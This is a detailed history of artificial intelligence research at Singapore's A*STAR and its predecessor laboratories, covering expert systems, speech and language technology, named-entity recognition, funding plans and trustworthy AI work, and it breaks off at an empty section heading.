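# A history of artificial intelligence research at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency

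## The laboratories that came before, 1981 to 2002

The Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) is the Singapore government's lead research agency. It runs institutes in fields from genomics to chemical engineering, and most of its work on artificial intelligence took place at one of them, the Institute for Infocomm Research (I²R, pronounced "i-squared-r"). I²R opened in November 2002, and A*STAR merged it into a new institute in mid-2026. I²R had taken over the research of a series of public laboratories dating back to 1981.

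Four technical ideas recur in this history. Pattern recognition sorts raw input, such as a stretch of sound or a scanned page, into categories, such as words or letters. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model that infers a hidden sequence (the words someone spoke) from an observed one (the sounds a microphone picked up). Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks that learn their own features from data. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Up to 2002 the laboratories worked mostly with statistical models and hand-written rules, and deep learning and foundation models came later.

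Singapore has set its research priorities and budgets in five-year national plans since 1991, according to the National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise*. Since 2010 each plan has been called Research, Innovation and Enterprise, or RIE. The Ministry of Trade and Industry (2006) put the first plan, of 1991, at S$2 billion and the second, of 1996, at S$4 billion. The second plan ended in 2000. The third ran from then until 2005 and had S$6 billion, of which A*STAR received S$4 billion for all its fields, including biology and chemistry. The current plan, RIE2030, has S$37 billion, according to *Singapore invests S$37 billion in RIE2030 research plan*, from the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that courts foreign investors. Over roughly the span of the first three plans, national spending on research rose from 0.85% of GDP in 1990 to 2.25% in 2004, according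 to the ministry's figures.

The National Science and Technology Board, which became A*STAR in January 2002, wrote the 1991 plan and was blunt about what the money was for. *20 Years of Science and Technology in Singapore*, A*STAR's 2011 commemorative history, says research "must produce results eventually relevant to our economic competitiveness". The country's computing laboratories were already working toward that aim before the board existed.

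### Two laboratories and a port

One of these laboratories, the Institute of Systems Science (ISS), began as a school for executives that IBM and the National University of Singapore set up in 1981 under a four-year partnership. ISS began research in August 1985, when it opened an applied research group under Ifay Chang. IBM lent Chang from its Watson research centre, along with three other senior managers. Juzar Motiwalla, from the university, took over the group in 1989.

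The other laboratory, the Information Technology Institute (ITI), was set up in 1986 as the applied research arm of the National Computer Board, the government's computing agency. The National Library Board (2021) dates the agency to 1 September 1981 and lists its main duties as computerising the civil service, coordinating computer training and building up a computer services industry. In 1986 the government also launched a National Information Technology Plan for the wider economy.

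ITI left a good record of one early AI project, an expert system for planning at the Port of Singapore. Expert systems are programs that apply rules of thumb collected from human specialists. *Planning the Discharging and Loading of Container Ships* (Chew, Gill and Lim, 1989) describes the task. Before a container ship docked, a planner decided which crane would move which containers and in what order. The containers were stacked, so some had to move before others. Cranes needed clearance from one another, the ship had to stay level, and some containers had to catch a connecting vessel. Planners usually needed many attempts to produce a workable schedule.

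The ITI team spent three months learning the planners' methods and four more on a prototype. They looked at general-purpose planning programs from AI research and judged that none would be ready within their two-year deadline, so they copied the way the planners worked. The program's splitter divided the containers among the cranes according to the port's established practice. Its sequencer simulated the work and looked for broken constraints. If it found one it could not repair, the splitter applied a remedy for that type of problem and divided the containers again. When no remedy fitted, or the same problem came up twice, the program handed the half-finished plan to a person in a form they could read and correct. The team thought this last step essential because a person had to take responsibility for the compromises in a plan, and it was impossible to list every odd constraint in advance.

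The port began using a first version in June 1988, with the sequencer but without the splitter. That November it helped to plan 130 of the 600 ships that called. Planning those ships took less than half as long as before, and the port used almost all of the computer-generated schedules unchanged. Chew and colleagues acknowledged that these were mostly the simpler cases. They were also reporting on their own product after half a year of use. The project had a budget of US$1.5 million and had taken 19 person-years of work. The fully automated version was about to enter testing.

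Some outside evidence suggests that the system was more than a demonstration. A chronology of the port in the Nippon Foundation's library records that the system won an award from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1989. It also records that the port introduced a larger terminal system in 1990, with expert systems for ship planning, berth allocation, yard planning and the gates. The second entry is better evidence, because the port probably would not have built more such tools if the first had been useless. *In Asia, robots are on the march* (da Silva, 1996) quoted the Australian-based researcher Norman Foo calling Singapore "very much a world leader in the application of AI". Foo had reason to be favourable, since he was co-chairing a conference at which Motiwalla would give the keynote. But he was praising Singapore's application of AI, which is what the laboratories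 had set out to do.

### Dictating Chinese

At ISS the researchers turned to entering Chinese text into computers, a problem with a far larger market. Written Chinese uses thousands of characters, too many for a practical keyboard to have a key for each. A typist has to spell a character by its sound and pick it from a list, or build it from its parts using a code that takes practice to learn. Dictation would avoid both methods if the computer could keep up with the speaker.

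Mandarin speech is difficult to transcribe because the language has few distinct syllables and many characters share each one. The syllable *shī* could be the character for "poem", "lion", "wet" or "teacher", but the word *lǎoshī* nearly always means "teacher". This is a good reason to build a dictation system around whole words, as Gao, Hon and colleagues (1995) did in *Tangerine*. Their system, based on Apple's PlainTalk speech recognition technology, matched dictated Mandarin against a vocabulary of words and displayed the corresponding characters.

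The 1995 version of Tangerine could recognise more than 11,000 words, up from 5,000, and made 50 to 80% fewer recognition errors than before. Improving both at once is difficult because each added word is another that the recogniser can confuse with the right one. However, the team measured the reduction against its own earlier system, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether the new version was accurate enough for people to keep using it.

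Apple's research centre in Singapore developed Chinese input products for the Macintosh. The South China Morning Post reported in *Apple creates dictation kit for Cantonese* that the company's Chinese Dictation Kit had won critical acclaim. Apple had started with Mandarin and was about to preview a version for Cantonese, which the newspaper said about 60 million people spoke in Hong Kong and southern China.

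### Kent Ridge Digital Labs

In 1998 the National Science and Technology Board, which wrote the national research plans, took over the ISS research group from a university and ITI from a government computing agency. It merged them to form Kent Ridge Digital Labs (KRDL), with Motiwalla as chief executive.

Language remained a large part of the work. Rajaraman (1999), in *Text Mining Group @KRDL, Singapore*, described a group that extracted information from large collections of documents in Chinese and Malay as well as English. Most text mining tools of the time handled only English, which the group saw as an opportunity. It also worked on faster algorithms that could update themselves as new documents arrived, and on ways to incorporate specialist knowledge.

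KRDL also tried to make a business of translation. According to Internet News' *Singapore-Australia JV Works On Web-based Asian Translation Hub* (1999), by March 1999 it had ten years of work on machine translation for Asian languages behind it, most of which must have been done before KRDL existed. It planned to form a joint company with the Australian software developer Adacel to sell translation over the internet, with just over S$1 million to be invested across two years. The partners already had systems for Chinese, Malay, Indonesian and Thai, and promised Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese within a year. The article describes the founders' hopes before the company had a name, and gives little evidence of how well the translations read.

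### Finding names in text

In 1998 KRDL entered the seventh Message Understanding Conference (MUC-7), one of a series of American contests in which every team ran its program on the same texts and the organisers scored the output. One task was to find the names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, sums of money and percentages. This task matters because a program that cannot tell who a sentence is about can extract little else from it.

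In *Description of the Kent Ridge Digital Labs System Used for MUC-7*, Yu, Bai and Wu treated the task as labelling. Every word gets a tag, and neighbouring words with the same tag make up a name. One of their examples is a sentence about a balloon owned by "Richard Branson, chairman of Virgin Atlantic Airways". The table below shows the tags for that phrase, along with a cruder description of each word that becomes important later.

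| Word | Tag | Word class |
|---|---|---|
| by | none | the word itself |
| Richard | PERSON | capitalised, not a common word |
| Branson | PERSON | capitalised, not a common word |
| , | none | the comma itself |
| chairman | none | lower-case word |
| of | none | the word itself |
| Virgin | ORG | common word with a capital |
| Atlantic | ORG | on a list of locations |
| Airways | ORG | common word with a capital |

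The program's job is to find the most probable sequence of tags *t* for a given sequence of words *w*. By the rules of probability, this is the same as finding the tags that make the tags and words together most probable. That joint probability is a long product. For each position *k* it contains the probability of the tag given everything before it, and then the probability of the word given its tag and everything before it. Nobody has enough text to estimate such numbers, because almost every sentence has a history that has never occurred before. So the KRDL team cut the history short, with two approximations:

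P(tₖ | all earlier tags and words) ≈ P(tₖ | tₖ₋₁, tₖ₋₂)

P(wₖ | all earlier tags and words, and tₖ) ≈ P(wₖ | tₖ, tₖ₋₁)

Under the first assumption, a tag depends only on the two tags before it. Under the second, a word depends only on its own tag and the tag before it. For "Branson", the program finds how often a PERSON tag follows an untagged word and then another PERSON, and how often "Branson" appears as the second or later word of a person's name. It multiplies the two numbers, does the same at every other position, and compares the overall products for different taggings. This is called a hidden Markov model because the tags are hidden and must be inferred from the words.

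With seven kinds of name and a "none" tag, the nine items in the table have 8⁹ possible taggings, about 134 million, so trying them all would take too long. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for these models, instead works from left to right and keeps only the best tagging so far for each possible pair of latest tags. That leaves at most 512 extensions to check per word.

If a word such as "Branson" was not in the training text, its estimated probability is zero under every tag, so the model cannot choose one. The program then uses evidence about a class of words instead, a method called back-off. The English system had two levels of class. A computer grouped words automatically for the first level. For the second, the team defined about 30 classes by spelling, such as "all capitals" or "contains a digit and a colon". Roughly 100 special words, including "of" and "the", were never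 replaced by a class, and words from lists of places, companies and surnames each took the class of their list.

A class can carry a surprising amount of information. In the training text, common words with a capital letter in mid-sentence were part of an organisation's name 7,525 times, of a place name 896 times and of a person's name only 195 times. They were part of no name at all 8,493 times, though, and the example sentence shows the trouble this causes. The balloon in it was the Virgin Global Challenger, three capitalised common words that look just like a company and should get no tag. (The scheme as printed is also a simplification. The team used a more complicated one in the contest and admitted that it had not tested whether the complications helped.)

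Names are harder to find in Chinese because it has no capital letters or spaces between words, and nearly every character that appears in a name is also an ordinary word. The team therefore had to find the names and the word boundaries together. It had about 500,000 words of newspaper and news agency text in which people had checked every word boundary, and lists of names that included 67,616 people. For dates, times, money and percentages, it used hand-written patterns.

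The contest scored each entry by F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the program's answers that are right and recall R is the share of the right answers that it finds. KRDL scored 86.38% in Chinese and 77.74% in English. Versions of the score weighted towards precision or recall show that the English system tended to miss names, while the Chinese system more often marked things that were not names. The Chinese score was higher even though Chinese is the harder language. The tests used different texts, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the Chinese system also had the advantage of growing out of a program Bai had already built for splitting Chinese into words.

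These numbers are respectable given that Yu and colleagues had three people, each working half time, for less than six months. They admitted that they had not had time to read the contest guidelines carefully.

### What the features were worth

Four years later, Zhou and Su did much better in English at KRDL's successor, the Laboratories for Information Technology (LIT). Their July 2002 paper, *Named Entity Recognition using an HMM-based Chunk Tagger*, reported an F-measure of 94.1% on the MUC-7 English test.

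They changed the model and the evidence that went into it. A standard hidden Markov model asks how probable each word is, given its tag. Zhou and Su turned the question round and asked how probable each tag is, given the words. With T for the whole sequence of tags and G for the whole sequence of words and their features, their formula is

log P(T | G) = log P(T) − Σ log P(tᵢ) + Σ log P(tᵢ | G)

The first two terms measure how well the tags fit together as a sequence. The last term lets the text on both sides of a word influence its tag. In principle the program could use the whole text, but because data are scarce, it used context from at most two places to the left or right, and progressively less when necessary.

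The evidence was of four kinds. The simplest was spelling: capitals, digits, full stops. Next came trigger words that point to a name, such as "Mr." before a person or "Ltd" at the end of a company, which the two researchers collected half by hand from the training text. They then added name lists from websites, with 10,000 famous people, 10,000 organisations and 5,000 places. Finally, the program kept a record of names it had already found in the document, so that "Gates" on its own would count as a person if "Bill Gates" had come earlier. Zhou and Su ran the system with different combinations of these:

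| Features in use | F-measure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 77.6% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Spelling and trigger words | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Spelling, trigger words and name lists | 89.3% | 90.5% | 88.2% |
| Spelling, trigger words and earlier names | 92.9% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| All four | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.5% |

The model is the same in every row, so the difference between 77.6% and 94.1% comes from the information people chose for it to use. About 900 trigger words added almost ten points. The 25,000 listed names added only 1.2 points once everything else was in place, and Zhou and Su found that they helped mainly with names so famous that writers give no clue to what they are, like IBM or Bach. The researchers also tried adding each word's part of speech, but the score fell by two points.

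The amount of training text also suggests that a shortage of data was not KRDL's main problem. The 1998 team had 7.2 megabytes of English. Zhou and Su used about 0.7 megabytes for the MUC-7 test, a tenth as much, and found that 0.2 would have been enough to reach 90%. Their text came from the contest itself, with labels that followed its rules, which must account for some of the gap. In both systems, the statistics weighed clues against one another more consistently than a person writing rules could. But people still had to think of the clues, and most were about English, such as capital letters, which Chinese does not have.

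Zhou and Su achieved their 94.1% under easier conditions than the contest entrants faced. They wrote that their system beat every published rival, including those with hand-written rules, which had until then led systems that learned from data by about two points. The rivals had entered a contest with a deadline and an unseen test, while Zhou and Su used test data that had been in circulation since 1998. They kept it separate from their training text, but no organiser limited them to a single attempt, and four years of published results had shown what worked. Fairer evidence of quality is that an earlier version of their tagger, which split sentences into phrases, ranked as the best individual system at a contest in 2000.

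### One institute out of many

LIT was formed on 1 January 2002, when KRDL merged with the Centre for Signal Processing at Nanyang Technological University. Signal processing underlies speech recognition, which I²R later pursued. Also on 1 January, a wireless centre and an optical research group from the two universities became the Institute of Communications Research. The two institutes merged on 15 November 2002 to form I²R, with Lawrence Wong of the National University of Singapore as its first executive director.

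Philip Yeo, A*STAR's chairman, pushed to consolidate the agency's science and engineering institutes, "ideally into five". Hang Chang Chieh, the deputy chairman, had to carry this out and bargained for six or seven. Hang told A*STAR's historians that separate laboratories risked duplicating one another's work, and that it had been hard to persuade people "to give up their small territories". In return, Hang offered them hardware, software and communications research under one roof and an end to worries about funding. A*STAR dissolved the old laboratories' boards, reviewed the laboratories' research programmes and began to manage the institutes directly through its Science and Engineering Research Council.

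## Speech, vision and the move to deep learning, 2002 to 2020

Li Haizhou led I²R's speech and language group. By 2009 he headed a department of Human Language Technology, according to the institute's announcement of his election to the board of the International Speech Communication Association, the largest professional body in the field (I2R, 2009).

One of the group's early problems was identifying which language a person is speaking. Software usually needs this information before it can transcribe or translate a recording. Written languages can often be identified by their script, but speech is harder because people speak thousands of languages with only a few hundred distinct sounds, as Li and Ma (2005) pointed out in *A Phonotactic Language Model for Spoken Language Identification*. A single sound such as "k" or "a" is therefore almost no help. Languages differ more in how often each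 sound occurs and in which sounds follow which. Li and Ma therefore treated a recording as a document and counted its sounds the way a search engine counts words, an approach they called "bag-of-sounds". On 1,492 half-minute clips of telephone speech in 12 languages, their program chose the wrong language 14.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the standard method.

### How the counting worked

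Ma and Li (2006) described a fuller version in *A Comparative Study of Four Language Identification Systems*. It began with 258 speech sounds from English, Mandarin, German, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers trained a hidden Markov model for each sound, using less than an hour of speech per language, transcribed phonetically by hand. They then ran the models over about 20 hours of conversation in each of 12 languages, for which they had no phonetic transcripts. They treated the output as correct, used it to divide the speech into segments, and retrained each model on the segments assigned to it. After several rounds, the models had moved from the phoneticians' categories towards distinctions that the recordings supported. In an earlier experiment with 128 sounds, this retraining had reduced the error rate from 19.2% to 13.9%.

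To identify a new clip, the system passes it through six recognisers, one for each of the original languages. Each transcribes the clip using only its own sounds, much as an English speaker might write down Tamil in English syllables. The system then counts every sound and every pair of neighbouring sounds in each transcript. The transcript s-a-t-a, for example, gives one "s", two "a"s and one "t", plus one each of the pairs "sa", "at" and "ta". A recogniser with *n* sounds has *n* single counts and *n*² pair counts. The six recognisers had 48, 39, 52, 51, 32 and 36 sounds, so a clip becomes a list of 11,708 numbers.

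Some counts are more useful than others. The researchers borrowed a weighting from text search, which multiplies each count by

log(D / d)

where D is the number of training recordings and d is the number that contain the sound or pair in question. A pair that turns up in every recording gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, and drops out.

The last step is to classify the list. The system does this with support vector machines, programs that find the boundary that best separates two groups of points, in this case two languages. The training data covered 15 languages and dialects, which make 105 pairs, so the system uses 105 of these programs, and each gives the clip a score. To decide whether the clip is in Korean, for example, the system compares how well the 105 scores fit a statistical model of Korean clips with how well they fit a model of clips in all the competing languages.

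Ma and Li compared the counting method with the standard one, which estimates how probable each transcript would be in each language. Both methods used the same sounds and were tested on telephone speech from evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table gives equal error rates. A system that decides whether a language is present can miss it or report it when it is absent, and the equal error rate is the rate of each mistake when the system is set so that the two rates are equal.

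| NIST test | 30 seconds, counting | 30 seconds, standard | 3 seconds, counting | 3 seconds, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2.75% | 2.92% | 21.16% | 18.61% |
| 2003, without Russian | 3.62% | 4.54% | 21.25% | 20.37% |
| 2005, without German | 5.78% | 6.76% | 24.23% | 22.48% |

Counting won on long clips and lost on short ones. That makes sense, because three seconds of speech hold only a few dozen sounds and nearly all of the 11,708 counts are zero. (The rates for long clips look far better than the 14.9% of 2005, but partly because a yes-or-no question is easier than choosing one language out of twelve.)

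The counting also seems to have mattered less than the retrained sounds. Ma and Li quoted 5.6% on the 1996 test for another team's version of the standard method. Their own version scored 2.92%, and switching to counts removed only another 0.17 points. The two teams' systems differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the most valuable part of the work was using the recordings to revise the sound categories that people had started with.

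### Entering the contests

By 2003 another team had reached 2.7% on the 1996 test by combining three methods. I²R took the same approach on a larger scale in its entry to NIST's 2007 language evaluation. The entry, which Li, Ma and colleagues described in *NIST 2007 Language Recognition Evaluation*, added up weighted scores from ten classifiers. Five used sequences of sounds, two of them with recognisers from the Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic, and five worked directly from the acoustic signal. The main test had 14 languages. On 30-second clips, the equal error rate was 1.67% when every clip was in one of those languages and 2.34% when clips in other languages were mixed in.

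The other tests that year were much harder. These are the results for 30-second clips in known languages and dialects:

| Task | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 14 languages | 1.67% |
| Cantonese, Mandarin, Min and Wu | 4.90% |
| American and Indian English | 9.38% |
| Mainland and Taiwan Mandarin | 12.66% |
| Caribbean and other Spanish | 27.97% |
| Hindi and Urdu | 32.34% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the system had learned little about the last two pairs. Everyday Hindi and Urdu sound much alike, so a method that counts sounds has few differences to detect. Li and colleagues called their results state-of-the-art but gave no ranking.

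The group also worked on speaker recognition, in which a computer decides whether two recordings are of the same person. NIST has run evaluations of this since 1996, and more than 75 research sites have taken part. In 2008 I²R led a joint entry called I4U with four universities. The core test that year was difficult because it mixed telephone calls, calls recorded through a separate microphone, and interviews, and a different microphone changes how a voice sounds. The best of the team's seven classifiers described a recording as an average voice plus two adjustments, one for the speaker (300 numbers) and one for the equipment (200 numbers), so that it could discount the equipment's effect.

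Combining all seven classifiers reduced the weighted sum of misses and false alarms by 22% compared with the best single classifier. The reduction had been 67% on the team's own practice data, but the practice interviews came from only six people, which probably made the system look better than it was. Even so, Li, Ma and colleagues reported in *The I4U System in NIST 2008 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that their core-test results were "among the best-performing submissions".

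I²R (2008) announced in a press release that its team had come first, ahead of 45 other institutions. It is unclear which test this refers to. Besides the core test, I²R had a separate system for recordings that combine both sides of a phone call in one channel. Sun, Ma and colleagues describe it in *The IIR NIST SRE 2008 and 2010 Summed Channel Speaker Recognition Systems*.

The same uncertainty surrounds 2012. I4U had grown to nine institutions and 17 systems, five of them from I²R, and NIST had made the test harder by including noisy recordings. Saeidi, Lee and colleagues, in *I4U submission to NIST SRE 2012*, reported these equal error rates for the combined entry on interviews:

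| Test recordings | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews without added noise | 3.62% | 3.96% |
| Interviews with added noise | 3.25% | 2.81% |

Results were better for the noisy interviews, perhaps because the team had tuned its systems for noise. Collaboration helped more in some conditions than in others. For men without added noise, one I²R system scored 3.74% by itself, and adding the other 16 improved that by about a tenth of a point, though some mislabelled scores in the submission may have made the combined result slightly worse. Saeidi and colleagues placed the entry among the top performers. I²R's *Inventing the Future*, a set of promotional slides, claims first place in an "Accuracy Ranking" without naming a test condition. "Among the best" is the safer description for both years, and still a strong result in externally set tests.

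### Abacus, Baidu and the joint laboratories

The group combined its speech and language tools in a suite called the Abacus engine. It could identify a speaker and their language, dialect and accent, and translate between languages, according to a speech by government minister S. Iswaran (2013), *Mr S. Iswaran at the President's Science And Technology Awards 2013*. At that ceremony, Li, Ma Bin, Aw Ai Ti and Su Jian received the President's Technology Award for the engine. Su had also worked on the 2002 name-finding system.

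The best-known product came through Baidu, the Chinese search company, which opened a joint laboratory with I²R in 2012. (A*STAR's own documents give the starting month as February, March or July.) In November that year Lenovo began selling the A586, a phone that owners could unlock by speaking a passphrase. Engadget's *Lenovo A586 touts voice unlock through Baidu, A*STAR verification tech* (2012) reprinted the laboratory's press release, which called this the first speaker verification technology in a smartphone. A launch shows that a manufacturer thought the technology good enough to sell, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy than a NIST test of how often the lock let in the wrong person.

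Baidu used the laboratory for more than voice locks. A*STAR's *Baidu* lists two features from 2013, a music search that recognises a tune and Thai translation built on the laboratory's language resources. In 2016 Baidu's cloud service added tools for finding names in Thai text and splitting the text into words. Thai is written without spaces between words, so splitting it posed the same problem KRDL had faced with Chinese in 1998.

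I²R soon repeated the arrangement with other companies and public bodies. By March 2014 it had 13 joint laboratories with more than 130 research staff, according to I2R (2014). The partners, including DBS Bank, the carmaker BYD and Singapore's Land Transport Authority, had put in over S$50 million, and I²R supplied space and expertise.

Singapore's officials had long wanted public research to work this way. According to A*STAR's history of the period, the Science Council, a government advisory body founded in 1967, told its committees that research should be "purposeful and largely applied in nature". The argument for this approach is that companies help pay for research and keep it relevant, since they have a reason to use what they pay for. Tan Geok Leng, who ran A*STAR's Science and Engineering Research Council, said in 2014 that the agency's aim was research that would "address industry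 needs". In computing, the step from laboratory to product can also be short. Marianne Winslett, who directed an A*STAR-funded centre for digital research, described the gap between basic research and commercial potential in interactive media as narrow.

There is a reasonable case that the joint laboratories make more sense as an addition to open research than as a replacement for it. A partner's priorities are not always a good use of a public laboratory. The work with Ping An, a Chinese insurer, aimed to help the company close more sales and sell its existing customers other kinds of policy. A company probably would not have paid in 2005 for research on telling Farsi from Tamil by counting sounds. Baidu could put a voice lock in a phone in 2012 because Li's group had spent years working on public test data, publishing its methods and comparing them with everyone else's. The joint laboratories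 drew on that knowledge. The S$50 million shows how much partners were willing to spend, but it is a poor measure of what Singapore got back.

### Cameras and brain signals

Industry also shaped the work on computer vision. I²R and PUB, Singapore's water agency, developed a system that monitors fish in tanks through cameras and alerts staff when the fish behave in a way that suggests a problem with the water. ZWEEC Analytics, a start-up from the institute, took the system to market. Other researchers worked on reading text in images. According to its slides, I²R came first in two 2013 contests, one for separating writing from the background of scanned documents and the other for finding text in photographs. The institute also studied brain-computer interfaces, which turn the brain's electrical activity into signals a computer can use, and one of its start-ups used these interfaces for attention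 training.

A pill-identification program from the Advanced Digital Sciences Center, which Winslett directed, is a good example of how vision systems worked before deep learning. A*STAR had given S$75 million to open the centre with the University of Illinois in 2009. A*STAR's *Spotlight on the Advanced Digital Sciences Center* (2012) describes the program, by Gang Wang and colleagues, which identified pills from a photograph by finding the closest match among hundreds of thousands of images. Because the same pill looks different under another lamp or from another angle, the researchers designed "advanced image features", ways of describing a picture that stay much the same despite such changes.

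### RIE2020 and AI Singapore

The S$19 billion national plan for 2016 to 2020, RIE2020, steered a good part of A*STAR's AI research towards factories. The government committed S$3.3 billion, or 17% of the total, to advanced manufacturing and engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence Research in Singapore* (Varakantham, An and colleagues, 2017). The paper lists the problems that researchers hoped to solve with AI: companies overstocked because they could not predict demand, last-minute changes upset schedules, and machines stood idle during maintenance and set-up.

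Varakantham and colleagues named A*STAR as a primary driver of the manufacturing research, but credited the universities with most of the work on transport, security and health. Their survey does not mention I²R or speech recognition. All four researchers worked at universities and covered only research that served the government's "smart nation" programme, so the omission is hardly a judgement on I²R. The survey does show that by 2017 AI research in Singapore had spread well beyond the public laboratories where much of it began.

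AI became a larger priority late in the RIE2020 plan. In March 2019 the council that oversees national research added S$540 million for fields such as AI, robotics and supercomputing, bringing their total to S$900 million, as Tham (2019) reported in *Expert Opinion on AI in Singapore*. This was two and a half times the earlier allocation but still less than 5% of the plan, and it was for research across the whole country, not just at A*STAR.

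The main national programme in the field, AI Singapore, began in 2017. The National University of Singapore hosts it, not A*STAR. Training was a large part of its work. It planned to teach AI skills to 12,200 people over three years, and more than 3,000 had finished by the time of the top-up. Under its 100 Experiments scheme, organisations brought it problems and shared the cost of solving them.

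Several of them asked for a system that could transcribe the way Singaporeans talk. People there often switch between English, Mandarin and other Chinese languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In July 2018 AI Singapore opened a speech laboratory to develop such a system. Li, by then a professor at the National University of Singapore, led it with Chng Eng Siong of Nanyang Technological University, who had worked on the 2008 speaker evaluation. The laboratory started with five engineers and expected S$2.5 million over three years, half from AI Singapore and half from its partners. The first partner was the civil defence force, which took almost 200,000 emergency calls a year and wanted software to note down the details while its staff talked to the caller.

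AI Singapore (2018) called Li and Chng's recogniser the world's first for mixed-language speech to use deep learning. Li said it outperformed commercial systems, but the announcement gave no error rates. A*STAR no longer had the best-known leader of its speech research, and a programme at a university was now using some of the expertise I²R had built up.

### Features that nobody chose

Until deep learning arrived, people decided how to describe the input before a program learned anything from it. Zhou and Su picked trigger words such as "Mr.", and Wang's team designed its image features. Ma and Li used the recordings to revise their sound categories, but still chose how to measure the speech. Their system turned each short slice of speech into 39 numbers. Thirteen described the shape and energy of the sound, 13 described how fast those values were changing, and 13 described how fast the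 change itself was changing.

A deep network can start from data much closer to the raw signal. Each layer computes weighted sums of the outputs of the layer below and passes them through a simple function. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the final output. The early layers come to respond to patterns that help reduce these errors, including ones that no engineer would have thought to list. This approach needs more data and computing power.

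Machine maintenance suits this approach because an engine produces a constant stream of sensor readings, and few people could say in advance which combination indicates a problem. It was also one of the problems on the manufacturing list. In September 2021, A*STAR reported that its researchers could compress deep learning models for predicting machine failures without making them perform worse. A small model can run on a cheap processor next to the machine, so every reading does not have to be sent to a distant computer.

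I²R tackled a similar problem in a joint laboratory with Singapore Airlines. Its software searches flight sensor data for signs that an important component is about to fail, so that engineers can replace it before it delays an aircraft. A*STAR's *I2R's 20th Anniversary* describes the predictions as highly accurate but does not say whether the system uses the compressed models. Accuracy is a poor measure here because such components seldom fail, so a program that never predicted a failure would almost always be right. The airline needs to know how many failures the system misses and how many working parts it flags, the two kinds of mistake that NIST had measured in speech.

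I²R developed RadiLogic with Tan Tock Seng Hospital to check chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia. It takes up to three seconds per image. A*STAR gives its accuracy as "up to 96%", which is a best case and doesn't separate missed patients from false alarms.

The need for data was a practical obstacle, especially with brain signals, which researchers have to record from one volunteer at a time. One way round it is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. As both improve, the fakes become more realistic, until researchers can add them to the training data. In May 2021 A*STAR described using the technique to classify sounds with much less training data. In July it reported that artificial brain waves made this way helped a brain-computer interface classify real ones.

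In March 2021, A*STAR reported on research suggesting that the best way to predict a machine's health may be to combine AI with what engineers already know about the machine.

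## Trustworthy AI research and testing, 2018 to 2026

By the late 2010s, organisations in Singapore were starting to use AI where a mistake could hurt someone. An AI in Health Grand Challenge in 2018 led to JARVIS-DHL, a project that tailors care for people with diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. In 2019 the insurer Sompo began working with the national programme AI Singapore on a fraud detector, and its customers now receive payouts within minutes. Bernice Khoo and Marvin Lee, two government officials, describe both projects in *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), an article in the Civil Service College's journal ETHOS. They credit the detector with a 90% rise in detection rates but do not report how often it wrongly suspects honest customers.

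The problem is more serious in eye screening. SELENA+, a deep learning system from the National University of Singapore and the national eye centre, helps to screen 120,000 to 200,000 people with diabetes each year, according to the National Research Foundation's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*. At present a person reviews every result. The plan is for SELENA+ to clear by itself the patients who need no referral, which the foundation expects to halve the reading work. Nobody would then check patients whose disease the program had missed. The clinics would need to know in advance how often it misses disease, and whether a new camera or a different group of patients makes it miss more.

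Trustworthy AI research covers ways to make AI systems robust, explainable, fair, private and safe, and to test whether they are. Khoo and Lee argued that it should be a priority because attackers could tamper with models used in transport or medicine, and because current models are black boxes, which gives people little basis for trusting their decisions.

Government guidance came before most of the research. Singapore published a governance framework for AI in 2019, updated it in 2020, and added one for generative AI in 2024. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) partly conflates these steps. A government can ask a company to show that its system is robust, but someone still has to work out how to measure robustness.

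### What RIE2025 paid for

The national research plan RIE2025 ran from April 2021 to March 2026. Its initial budget was S$25 billion, about 1% of GDP, for basic research, training, support for companies and work in four domains, according to the National Research Foundation's *Goals and Priorities Set under Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Plan* (2022). AI was meant to help in all four domains, but it belonged mainly to Smart Nation and Digital Economy, whose official aim was "a trusted smart nation". S. Iswaran, then communications minister, listed that domain's fields as AI, cybersecurity, "trust technologies", communications and quantum computing, The Edge Singapore reported.

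The government held back about 15% of the money at the start for opportunities that might come up, and the 2024 budget added S$3 billion, according to the Ministry of Finance (2024). This brought the total to S$28 billion. The National Research Foundation compared the first allocations with estimated spending:

| Part of RIE2025 | Allocated at the start | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Nation and Digital Economy | S$0.6 billion | S$2.0 billion |
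| Manufacturing, Trade and Connectivity | S$1.5 billion | S$2.6 billion |
| Human Health and Potential | S$3.2 billion | S$4.0 billion |
| Urban Solutions and Sustainability | S$1.2 billion | S$1.4 billion |
| Core work at universities and A*STAR institutes | S$7.3 billion | S$9.4 billion |

The digital domain's budget more than tripled, while no other row grew by as much as 75%. AI funding across the whole plan also came to about S$2 billion, or 7% of the total, but the two sums only partly overlap. The digital domain also paid for quantum and security research, and some AI projects drew on the health budget or core funding. The breakdown has no separate line for trust research.

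Much of A*STAR's AI work under the plan still served factories. In 2024 the agency set up a centre to help manufacturers adopt AI, and it has supported nearly 30 firms. One of them, the plastics company Sunningdale, expects an inspection system to save it over S$150,000 a year, based on early trials. The foundation acknowledged mixed results from a scheme that had funded technology ahead of industrial demand. Companies had trouble seeing what the projects would be worth to them, and the public researchers often paid too little attention to what industry needed. The government is replacing the scheme.

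### The Centre for Frontier AI Research

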